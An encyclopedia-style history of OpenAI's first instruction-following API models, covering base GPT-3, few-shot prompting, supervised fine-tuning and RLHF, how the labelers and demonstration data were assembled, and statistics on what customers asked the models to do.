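# OpenAI's first instruction-following API models: davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002

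## The GPT-3 API and the models that followed it

davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were the first language models that OpenAI sold specifically for carrying out written instructions. The company released them between January 2021 and March 2022 as successors to GPT-3, the text generator it had presented in May 2020. A customer could type a request in ordinary English and usually get an attempt at it back, whereas the original GPT-3 often produced more text in the manner of the request. OpenAI withdrew all three in January 2024.

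Most of the difficulty in telling these models' history comes from the name "InstructGPT", which was used for two different sets of models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it for research models they had trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI also used it for the models its customers were paying for, which it had trained by a different method.

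### What OpenAI sold from June 2020

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another. In this case, a developer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers and receives text in return. OpenAI (2020) described this as a "text in, text out" interface for virtually any English language task. People who didn't want to write code could use the Playground, a web page with a text box connected to the same models.

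OpenAI kept the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on its own servers. The company gave three reasons: it needed the revenue, few customers could have run models that large, and it wanted to be able to cut off abusers. As a side effect, outsiders had to rely on what the company chose to publish to learn how it had trained a given model.

The API began as a private beta. VentureBeat reported at the launch that use would be free for two months and open only to qualified customers. OpenAI also reviewed each proposed application before it could go live. The waitlist lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up directly and said tens of thousands were already using the platform. The first instruct model was therefore available only through the waitlist for most of its first year.

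The API offered four sizes of GPT-3, named alphabetically from smallest to largest: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. A developers' guide from Packt recommended starting with davinci and then checking whether a smaller model could do the job faster or more cheaply. The last prices listed on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page were $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for davinci and $0.40 for ada.

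OpenAI did not initially publish the sizes of these four models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, had described eight versions with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. EleutherAI, an open research group, therefore ran the API models on some of the same benchmarks and matched each one to the version with the closest scores. It estimated roughly 350 million parameters for ada, 1.3 billion for babbage, 6.7 billion for curie and 175 billion for davinci. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the best ending for a passage, davinci scored 78.1% and the paper's largest model scored 78.9%.

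EleutherAI called this only suggestive, but later evidence is consistent with it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used the same four figures. OpenAI's model index listed 175 billion parameters for davinci, 6.7 billion for curie and 1 billion for babbage, according to a developer who quoted it in the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?* The index was a late-2022 documentation page that OpenAI has since removed. It had no entry for ada, so the benchmark match remains the main evidence for that model's size.

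### Why a base model continues a request

All four were base models, which means that OpenAI had trained them only to predict the next token of existing text. Given the tokens so far, such a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next in the document. The loss is low when the model gave that token a high probability. Brown and colleagues trained each GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. To generate text, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats.

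This procedure treats a request like any other sentence. OpenAI's standard example, from its post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022), is the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The GPT-3 completion that OpenAI published was four more requests of the same kind, for explanations of the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution.

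That is a reasonable continuation. A bare line like that on a web page could easily be one item in a list of exercises, followed by another exercise. Some questions on the web do have answers underneath, so a base model also gives answers some probability, and another run of the same prompt might have produced one. Fortune (2022) wrote only that GPT-3 "might well" respond with similar phrases. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) used the same example and quoted Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making models act as people intend, as saying that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

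### Few-shot prompts

Customers got around the problem by writing the start of a document whose likely continuation was the answer they wanted. For example, a customer could write two or three similar requests, each followed by a short explanation suitable for a child, and then add the moon-landing request with "Answer:" beneath it. The most likely continuation was then an explanation. OpenAI recommended this approach at launch, telling customers that they could "program" the API by showing it a few examples.

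Brown and colleagues named three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds $K$ examples, typically between 10 and 100. The model's weights do not change in any of these cases, so the examples affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

How much the examples helped depended on the task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another question set, its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, is probably the most instructive case. Nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be exactly one word, so a language model also assigns some probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues recast the task as fill-in-the-blank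 and supplied several solved examples, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With a single example it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because one example is too few to show the pattern.

Including examples in the prompt had drawbacks. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the examples shared that space with the customer's own text and the reply. They also added to the bill for every call. Finding a prompt that worked took practice, which not every customer had. Ouyang and colleagues later noted that people seldom submitted plain instructions to the regular GPT-3 models. Customers may have learned that instructions didn't work well. Because they submitted so few, OpenAI had little real instruction data to train on when it started building models that could follow instructions.

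### Training on human answers and judgments

The alternative to careful prompting was to change the model's weights. To do this, OpenAI paid contractors, called labelers, to write example answers and to rate or rank model outputs. Example answers written for the model to imitate are called demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test.

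Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is further training on a chosen set $D$ of prompts $x$ with answers $y$. In its usual form the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of requests with good answers, and only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. After enough training, the most likely continuation of a request on its own is an answer. The formula is the same whoever wrote $y$. OpenAI trained its first instruct model on demonstrations, and later added outputs from its own models that labelers had given the top rating, a method it called FeedME. In both cases, the loss only raises the probability of answers in the training set and has no term for answers that labelers saw and disliked.

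Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, does make use of disliked answers. It starts with a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the InstructGPT paper, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

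$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's output and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Minimizing it pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The resulting scores are a rough guide to human judgment: in a test with several such networks, they predicted the choices of the labelers whose data had trained them about 72% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another, 73%.

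The language model then trains against those scores. It receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small so that training stays stable. The quantity they maximized was

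$$E\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, E\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x_{\text{pre}})\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from. The $\beta$ term penalizes drift from the supervised model. Without it, the model could find answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not rate highly. The $\gamma$ term mixes in next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text, $x_{\text{pre}}$, because PPO alone had made the models worse at some standard language benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called the version with this term PPO-ptx.

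The researchers also compared the largest PPO-ptx model with GPT-3 using a few-shot prefix added before each prompt. Two of them spent an hour each looking for the best prefix, and they kept the one with the highest reward-model score. Labelers preferred the PPO-ptx model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. Good prompting therefore narrowed the gap, though two people searching for an hour each may not have found the best prefix.

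### Two meanings of "InstructGPT"

In the InstructGPT paper, "InstructGPT" mainly refers to the PPO-ptx models, which came in sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The preference figures above are for these models.

OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT commercially, for its instruct series, a line of API models with further training to follow instructions. The January 2022 post described InstructGPT models that had "been in beta on the API for more than a year", which can only mean the product line. In a footnote to the same post, OpenAI disclosed that the versions then on the API came from a "similar but slightly different training method". The paper is also inconsistent, since one of its footnotes applies the name to earlier API models that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone.

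OpenAI's *Deprecations* page still lists the retired models text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 under "InstructGPT models". Only text-davinci-003 used PPO, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* A researcher who tested "InstructGPT" through the API before November 2022 was therefore testing a deployed instruct model, and the results provide little direct evidence about the reinforcement-learning models in the InstructGPT paper.

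### Names and dates

The release dates of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are better documented than those of the earlier models. OpenAI's launch post gives the day the API opened but doesn't name the four base models, and the claim that they were called ada to davinci from the start rests on later recollection. For the first instruct model, OpenAI confirmed only that it had deployed an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021, and the claim that this version was davinci-instruct-beta also rests on recollection. The date for text-davinci-001 is inferred from the January 2022 post, which doesn't name the model. OpenAI named text-davinci-002 in its announcement of new editing and insertion features, and The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reproduced a post by Leike about text-davinci-003, dated the same day that Scale AI gives for its release.

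| Model | Release | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 11 June 2020 | OpenAI's launch post for the API; model name from recollection |
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | Month from OpenAI; model name from recollection |
| text-davinci-001 | About 27 January 2022 | Inference from OpenAI's post of that day |
| text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | OpenAI's announcement, which names the model |
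| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | Scale AI, with Leike's post of the same day |

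## davinci-instruct-beta: training on written demonstrations

Customers sent the base models few instructions. They often sent text to continue instead, and Ouyang and colleagues gave the example "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." OpenAI therefore paid labelers to write the first prompts as well as the answers.

### The prompts labelers wrote

Labelers made up the tasks for what Ouyang and colleagues called "plain" prompts, and the researchers asked only that the tasks be varied. This gave OpenAI short, direct requests, but a contractor's idea of a task may have little to do with what a paying customer wants.

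"User-based" prompts addressed that drawback by using applications to the API waitlist, in which developers described what they planned to build, as a guide to demand. To keep the applications anonymous, one labeler read a list of them and wrote vague, high-level tasks, leaving out anything specific to a single application. Labelers then wrote prompts to fit the tasks. If a hotel chain had applied to automate its replies to complaints about late check-in, the labelers writing prompts might have seen only "answer customer complaints".

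Waitlist applications were probably an imperfect guide, since applicants wanted to be let in. In a November 2021 blog post, *Putting the future of artificial intelligence to the test (Exploring GPT-3)*, a developer recalled applying once, admitting they had no project in mind, and never hearing back. They later reapplied with an organization's email address and some carefully chosen use cases, and got access the next day. This was well after OpenAI had trained its first instruct model, but earlier applicants may have had the same incentive to come up with a project.

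For "few-shot" prompts, a labeler wrote one instruction together with several queries and their correct responses. Ouyang and colleagues' example is an instruction to give the sentiment of a tweet, where each query is a tweet and each response is "Positive" or "Negative". From $K$ such pairs they made $K$ training examples. If $I$ is the instruction and $(q_i, a_i)$ are the pairs, then example $i$ has the prompt and answer

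$$x_i = \big(I,\ \{(q_j, a_j) : j \neq i\},\ q_i\big), \qquad y_i = a_i.$$

Suppose a labeler writes the sentiment instruction and labels five tweets, so $K = 5$. In one training example, the prompt contains the instruction, tweets 2 to 5 with their labels, and tweet 1 without a label, and the model learns to produce the label for tweet 1. Doing the same for each of the other tweets gives five training examples, each with the other four labeled tweets in the prompt.

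This was an easy way to get more data from the same work, but the five examples are far from independent because they all teach the same task and each one's target label is visible in the other four. The number of training examples is therefore larger than the number of different instructions the model was trained on.

### Who the labelers were

OpenAI's screening test for the roughly 40 contractors was mostly about sensitive material, which Ouyang and colleagues defined as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and their choices were compared with the researchers' own. They also responded to some delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these responses from 1 to 7. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking and an average grade of 6 on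 the written responses, but treated these as soft cutoffs.

Candidates also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that collectively covered many groups, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic group. The final choice was partly subjective.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree. About the same share agreed that the pay was fair, while just under a third found the work repetitive. These figures cover the whole project's team. Ouyang and colleagues didn't report separate figures for the people who wrote data for the first model, who may have been a smaller or different group.

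The researchers also shaped the answers by writing the labelers' instructions and settling questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For indirect prompts, such as the opening of a story, they asked labelers to infer what the user wanted and to skip the prompt if that was very unclear. They had labelers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. OpenAI reversed that order for its final evaluations because it "really" cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but it had put off the difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

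The demonstrations probably contained few refusals. Among the training demonstrations that labelers annotated for these features, only 0.9% of prompts had sensitive content and 0.3% had an explicit safety constraint. Sensitive content was more common, at 6.9%, among the prompts used to train the reward model. The screening test therefore measured a skill that mattered more for ranking answers than for writing demonstrations.

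### The demonstration set

By the time of the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI had 12,725 training demonstrations. Labelers had written the prompts for 11,295 of them, and 1,430 answered prompts from customers. A further 1,653 were held back for validation, that is, for checking the model on examples outside its training data. Ouyang and colleagues reported lengths for the training and validation examples together:

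| Who wrote the prompt | Demonstrations | Prompt length in tokens, mean (median) | Answer length in tokens, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 12,845 | 437 (324) | 38 (18) |
| Customers | 1,533 | 153 (67) | 88 (39) |

The labeler-written prompts were long and their answers very short, largely because the few-shot format puts several solved examples in the prompt and may leave only a word or two to predict. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that this format was also why labeler-written prompts far outnumbered customer prompts. Early in the project, the labelers' interface asked for an instruction plus examples, and the researchers built several training examples from each submission.

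OpenAI didn't publish the number of distinct instructions. If all 11,295 prompts had come from instructions with five pairs each, there would have been only 2,259 instructions. The real mixture was more varied, since a quarter of the labeler-written prompts were 42 tokens or shorter. That leaves little room for solved examples, so plain requests must have been reasonably common.

Multiplying the counts by the mean lengths gives about 620,000 tokens of answers, including the validation set, compared with the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's original training. Customer prompts made up 11% of the training demonstrations but probably accounted for a bit over a fifth of the answer text, because their answers were longer.

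davinci-instruct-beta trained on less than this. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the early instruct model that customers used in the Playground had learned from a subset of the demonstrations. Its users then supplied the customer prompts for later training, so those 1,430 demonstrations can't have been part of the first model's data. The first model must have relied on labeler-written prompts, and OpenAI has never said how many.

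### The fine-tuning recipe

OpenAI also never published the training settings for davinci-instruct-beta. The closest published settings are those for the supervised models in the InstructGPT paper, which used the same basic method on the larger data set. Ouyang and colleagues trained these models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. For the 175-billion-parameter model, they processed eight examples at a time, which comes to roughly 25,000 weight updates if every demonstration was used. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and fell gradually to a tenth of that. They also used dropout, a standard precaution against memorizing the data, which randomly switched off 20% of certain connections during training.

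Sixteen epochs is a lot for such a small data set. The models' loss on the validation demonstrations began to rise after one epoch, which is a sign of overfitting and normally a reason to stop. But Ouyang and colleagues found that further training kept improving both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the models' answers.

One likely explanation is that the loss measures how much probability a model gives to the labeler's exact words, while many requests have many good answers. Suppose a prompt asks for a cat's name and the labeler wrote "Biscuit". If further training lowers the probability of "Biscuit" from 1% to 0.1% because the model now favors "Pepper", the loss on that word rises from $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$, even though a person rating the answer would be just as happy with "Pepper". The extra training may also have made the model more reliable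 at answering the request at all.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore picked their final supervised models by reward-model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The paper's supervised models thus benefited indirectly from the labelers' rankings, which didn't enter the training loss but helped determine which of several trained models the researchers kept. It's unclear whether OpenAI could have chosen davinci-instruct-beta this way. Most of the ranked outputs came from supervised models, so at least one such model had to exist before most of the ranking data did.

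Supervised fine-tuning took little compute. The largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. The largest PPO-ptx model took 60, and GPT-3 itself had taken 3,640, more than 700 times as much as the supervised model. In its January 2022 post, OpenAI said that one way to think of its fine-tuning was that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompting. OpenAI argued that so little extra training could teach the model only a limited amount that was new. This argument applies even more strongly to supervised fine-tuning alone, which used the least compute of any stage.

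### How people rated the supervised models

The InstructGPT paper gives some idea of how much demonstrations alone could achieve. Labelers compared how different models answered prompts from customers whose data hadn't been used in training. Plain GPT-3 did worst. GPT-3 with the best few-shot prefix the researchers had found did considerably better, supervised fine-tuning on written answers did better again, and the PPO models, which also learned from comparisons, did best. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model to the supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time.

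Most of the test prompts came from people using instruct models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results didn't change significantly. Labelers who had produced no training data also had similar preferences. Neither check removes the influence of OpenAI's labeling instructions, but the ranking doesn't seem to depend on one set of prompts or raters.

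The supervised model, trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, also beat two models trained on far more data. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of public language-processing tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples for each. Labelers preferred the FLAN version to the supervised model only 29.8% of the time and the T0 version only 26.8% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the two collections, which lean towards tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

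Labelers rated how each model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some of them already toxic. They scored each continuation for toxicity and, separately, for "continuity", or how plausible it would be as the next piece of text on a web page. The supervised model was the least toxic of those tested, but it also had the lowest continuity, and labelers liked its outputs least overall. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that it might be writing very short or degenerate responses, which could also explain its low toxicity.

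The demonstrations make this explanation more plausible, because half of the answers to labeler-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. But about 18% of the training prompts were requests for a continuation, so the model had some training on the task. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test whether answer length was the cause.

These results are only indirect evidence about davinci-instruct-beta. It was trained with the same method as the paper's supervised model, but with less data, no demonstrations for customer prompts, and perhaps no reward model to help choose the final version. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the two.

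### The beta and its versions

OpenAI released the first instruct model as a beta in January 2021 and announced it on its Slack channel for developers. It published little documentation. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) reports finding only one sentence of information, on OpenAI's website, which said that the instruct models shared the base models' abilities but were "better at understanding and following your instructions".

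They decided to test base davinci instead. Their experiments measured how models handled a task they hadn't trained on, natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. If OpenAI's undisclosed training data included that task, the comparison with other models would be unfair. They also worried about reproducibility, because at least two instruct models had appeared one after another while they were writing, and they couldn't tell whether an older version would stay available.

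*Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) lists davinci-instruct-beta as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, which agrees with Ouyang and colleagues' account.

OpenAI also offered a smaller instruct model, built on curie. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a Packt guide for developers, described instruct models for davinci and curie but none for babbage or ada. By 26 November 2021 the API offered three instruct models: curie-instruct-beta, davinci-instruct-beta and davinci-instruct-beta-v3. Trickster.dev's walkthrough *Introducing GPT-3* reproduced the API's model list, which included all three.

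The label "v3" implies a second version, and Thompson's list of model names in *The GPT-3 Family* includes "if-davinci-v2", "if-curie-v2" and "if-davinci:3.0.0". The "if" may stand for "instruction following". Thompson gave no dates or explanations for these names, so they only hint that OpenAI had intermediate versions. It is unknown how v3's training differed from the original's. It may have used more demonstrations, different settings or a different method, so results obtained with v3 may not apply to the January 2021 model.

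In the trickster.dev walkthrough, the developer first used the Playground's default settings to ask a riddle about a Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars, and got back "Epimenides is from Crete" over and over. The developer then switched to v3, asked for a Facebook advertisement for a handheld holographic projector, and got two fluent sentences of sales copy, which the developer thought better than anything they could have written.

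The model did less well when the developer asked for a Python script that would read a list of integers from standard input and print their sum. It returned a badly formatted function that added up a list but didn't read the input or print the result. The developer had limited replies to 64 tokens, which may not have left much room for the rest. Still, in both cases the model attempted the task from a one-sentence request with no examples.

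The original davinci-instruct-beta could do this too. The developer who had been on the waitlist used it to write the title and opening paragraphs of their blog post, with an instruction that ended "Make the opening sentence catchy and include a title." The model wrote a title and three paragraphs on the right subject. The developer was impressed, although the prose was generic and the first sentence wasn't especially catchy.

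OpenAI used v3 to produce training data for another model. *Fine-Tuned Q&A*, an OpenAI tutorial dated 10 March 2022, was about building a system that would answer questions from a given passage and decline when the passage didn't contain the answer. Base GPT-3 models tended to answer anyway and often made something up. The first part of the tutorial collected several thousand sections of Wikipedia articles about the 2020 Olympics. In the second part, *Creating a synthetic Q&A dataset*, v3 wrote questions about each section and then answered them. OpenAI warned readers that this was slow and expensive, and offered the data set as a download.

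## What customers asked the early instruct models to do

Once davinci-instruct-beta was in the Playground, OpenAI could see what customers asked of a model that would attempt plain requests. OpenAI had needed labelers to write the prompts for its first instruct model, but from January 2021 customers supplied them. Ouyang and colleagues used tens of thousands of these prompts to train and test the models in the InstructGPT paper, and their statistics on the prompts are the most detailed account of how people used the early deployed models.

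### How OpenAI collected the prompts

OpenAI took prompts only from the Playground, not from customers' finished applications. Ouyang and colleagues explained that this made it easier to get informed consent. Each time someone switched to an instruct model in the Playground, OpenAI warned them in a pop-up that it could use their prompts to train later models. It gave the same warning on Slack when it launched the beta.

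The researchers then removed near-duplicates by finding prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. They also kept at most about 200 prompts per customer. The paper's main text applies this limit to each user ID, but its appendix applies it to each organization, so it's unclear how many prompts a company with many Playground users could contribute.

OpenAI's researchers divided the data into training, validation and test sets by customer. If a customer had tried thirty variations on a product description, all thirty went into the same set. This kept a model from doing well in testing just because it had trained on similar prompts from the same customer. The researchers also filtered personal information out of the training prompts, and OpenAI said human annotators did this work.

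This left 31,144 customer prompts for training with PPO and 26,584 for training the reward model, in addition to the 1,430 that labelers answered with demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues didn't say how far these sets overlap. The PPO training set had an average of 6.01 prompts per customer, which implies about 5,200 customers. The PPO validation set had 16,185 prompts and an average of 31.55 per customer, which implies only about 510 customers. Ouyang and colleagues didn't explain this difference, but some customers clearly contributed many more prompts than others, even with the cap.

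Ouyang and colleagues published the conference version of their paper without the data, so outsiders have only summary statistics and a few dozen examples that the researchers made up to resemble real prompts.

### Use cases, lengths and constraints

Labelers sorted the prompts into ten use cases. The shares below are for the prompts used to train and validate the reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues found a similar distribution in the PPO prompts. The lengths come from a count of about 48,000 prompts with nearly the same use-case shares.

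| Use case | Share of prompts | Median length in tokens | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 52 | 130 |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 18 | 89 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 | 83 |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 | 386 |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 | 183 |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 | 424 |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 | 223 |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 | 180 |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 166 | 325 |
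| Extraction | 1.9% | 149 | 304 |

Generation means writing something new, such as a story, an advertisement or an email. The model answers an open question from what it learned in training, whereas a closed question comes with a passage, a list of facts or a set of possible answers. Rewriting includes translation.

Half of the open questions were 18 tokens or shorter, about one sentence. Summarization prompts were much longer because they usually included the text to be summarized, and chat prompts were much longer because they included the conversation so far. In every category, a minority of very long prompts pulled the mean well above the median.

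An explicit constraint, such as a limit of two paragraphs, appeared in 26.3% of the prompts in the reward model's training set. That figure excludes safety constraints, which appeared in only 0.4%. Labelers wrote a fifth of these prompts, so the rate among customers may have been somewhat different. The models in the InstructGPT paper did worse when an instruction combined several constraints, as in the paper's example of a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

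The test set contained 3,196 prompts, all from customers, with a median length of 49 tokens. Labelers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of them. The true share may have been higher, because OpenAI told labelers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. One example prompt that the researchers invented reads, in full, "start with where". Only 3.9% of the test prompts asked for advice, and 11.2% asked for content that expressed an opinion.

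Almost all of the data was in English. A language classifier classified 96% of it as English, but the researchers thought the true figure might be 99% or more because the classifier made mistakes.

### Prompts for instruct models and for base GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues also made up examples of what customers sent to the base GPT-3 models. Set side by side, the two lists show how customers adapted to the model they were using:

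| Use case | Sent to an instruct model | Sent to base GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | "Summarize this for a second-grade student:" and then the text | A parent's remark that their second grader asked what a passage means, the passage, and "I rephrased it for him in plain terms" |
| Classification | Some code, and then "What language is the code above written in?" | A list of companies with Apple and Facebook already categorized and the category for FedEx left blank |
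| Rewriting | "Rewrite the following text to be more light-hearted:" | A sentence with its correction into standard English, and then a second sentence with no correction |
| Extraction | "Extract all place names from the article below:" | The label "Text:", a passage, and the label "Keywords:" |
| Brainstorming | "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" | The heading "indie movie ideas:" and two ideas in a bulleted list |
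| Generation | "write rap lyrics on the topics mentioned in this news article" | A story that breaks off after "He hadn't even begun to" |

To get a simple summary from base GPT-3, a customer had to write a prompt describing a situation in which a parent had already written one, so that the summary was the natural next text. A customer of an instruct model could ask for the same summary directly.

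The two lists overlap in style, though. The instruct list includes tweets with their sentiments but no instruction, an article followed only by "Tl;dr:", and an unfinished sentence about a man at a market. The base list includes plain requests such as "Name some rare gems". Both lists have a chat prompt that opens with the same description of a helpful, creative, clever and very friendly assistant. Labelers classed 15.5% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as continuations, so a fair number of people kept using the old style with the new models.

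Every use case in the instruct list also appears in the base list. But Ouyang and colleagues published use-case shares only for the instruct models, so it is unclear whether customers of base GPT-3 wanted the same mix of tasks and expressed them differently, or wanted a different mix.

### The comparison with academic task collections

In 2021, academic researchers were also training models on instructions, but they got their examples by converting existing data sets. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced FLAN, combined 62 public data sets covering twelve types of task, with ten instruction templates written for each data set. For instance, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative can become thousands of prompts to judge whether a review is positive.

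T0, from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), used the same approach but selected its training data differently, from a larger pool of prompts for tasks such as sentiment analysis, question answering and natural language inference. The pool left out programming languages, according to *BLOOM* (2022), a paper on an openly available language model.

Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets to test whether any broad set of instructions would work as well as customer prompts with answers written by paid workers. T0 had 96 million examples and FLAN 1.2 million, so the researchers sampled a million from T0 to make the two comparable. They used their reward model to pick the best version from each training run. The FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, which suggests that more data of the same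 kind wouldn't have helped much.

Labelers preferred the largest PPO-ptx model to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the FLAN and T0 models above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 plus a good few-shot prefix. Ouyang and colleagues called both models "slightly worse" than the model trained only on demonstrations. That description seems too mild, because each won less than 30% of its comparisons with the demonstration-trained model.

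The use-case table supports the researchers' explanation that academic data sets lean towards tasks a computer can grade. Classification and both kinds of question answering make up 18.5% of customer prompts, while generation and brainstorming make up 56.8%. A request for a story about a bear that makes friends with a seal has no single correct answer to grade against, so few academic data sets contain such requests.

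Their other explanation was that public data sets have less variety, at least in the kinds of inputs that users care about. Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, made a related point in a talk summarized in *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022). Asked why the trained models could also follow instructions in other languages and do some basic coding, he said he suspected it came from the diversity of customers' use cases. The paper has no experiment that varies diversity alone.

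The comparison favored OpenAI's data in at least two ways. The test prompts came from the same source as some of the training prompts, though from different customers, so OpenAI's models had been trained on similar requests. OpenAI's labelers also wrote answers meant to help a user, while many academic data sets supply a label or a short phrase. A FLAN model could lose because it had never been trained on story requests, or because it had learned to give short answers. The paper's table of benchmark scores omits the FLAN and T0 versions, so it doesn't show whether they would have scored higher on academic tasks.

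Still, other researchers found a similar mismatch in later data. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Siru Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,911 public data sets with about 94,000 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had chosen to share. Question answering and text classification made up more than two thirds of the data sets, while nearly all the user requests called for free-form text.

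People who share their conversations may not be typical users, and counting data sets gives small ones the same weight as large ones. But this sample didn't depend on OpenAI's waitlist or labelers, so it independently supports the claim that academic tasks were a poor match for what people typed.

Some later data sets reflect the influence of OpenAI's table and provide no new information about demand. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 human-written instructions and answers, of which 4,560 are for generation, 1,240 for open question answering and 1,120 for brainstorming. These proportions exactly match the InstructGPT shares because the creators modeled their collection on the paper.

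### From usage to demand

OpenAI concluded that the data behind FLAN and T0 was "not fully representative" of how people used deployed models, and the evidence supports this. The bolder claim that customers wanted models that follow their intentions is harder to assess, partly because one version of it is trivial. Ouyang and colleagues counted a model as following intentions if it obeyed an instruction, picked up the pattern in a few-shot prompt, or continued an unfinished story. By that definition, every customer wants a model that follows intentions, including those who were happy with base GPT-3. The claim could be false if it means that many customers would rather state a task than construct a document around it, or that OpenAI's labelers could tell what customers wanted.

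The best evidence for the bolder inference is that labelers' preferences also held on prompts written for base GPT-3, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on these than on instruct prompts. Customers had chosen the base model and tailored their prompts to it, so a prompt style unfamiliar to GPT-3 can't explain the result.

The base prompts also look like workarounds. Someone who types out the categories of Apple and Facebook before asking about FedEx presumably wants only FedEx's category. OpenAI's Long Ouyang described the same problem in the talk, saying that getting the original models to work reliably enough for commercial use took "a surprising amount of work" and was sometimes impossible. According to Ouyang, when the API was about to launch and there were no customer prompts to study yet, a colleague suggested building something easier to use. OpenAI later also cited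 customer feedback when it made the instruct models the default in January 2022.

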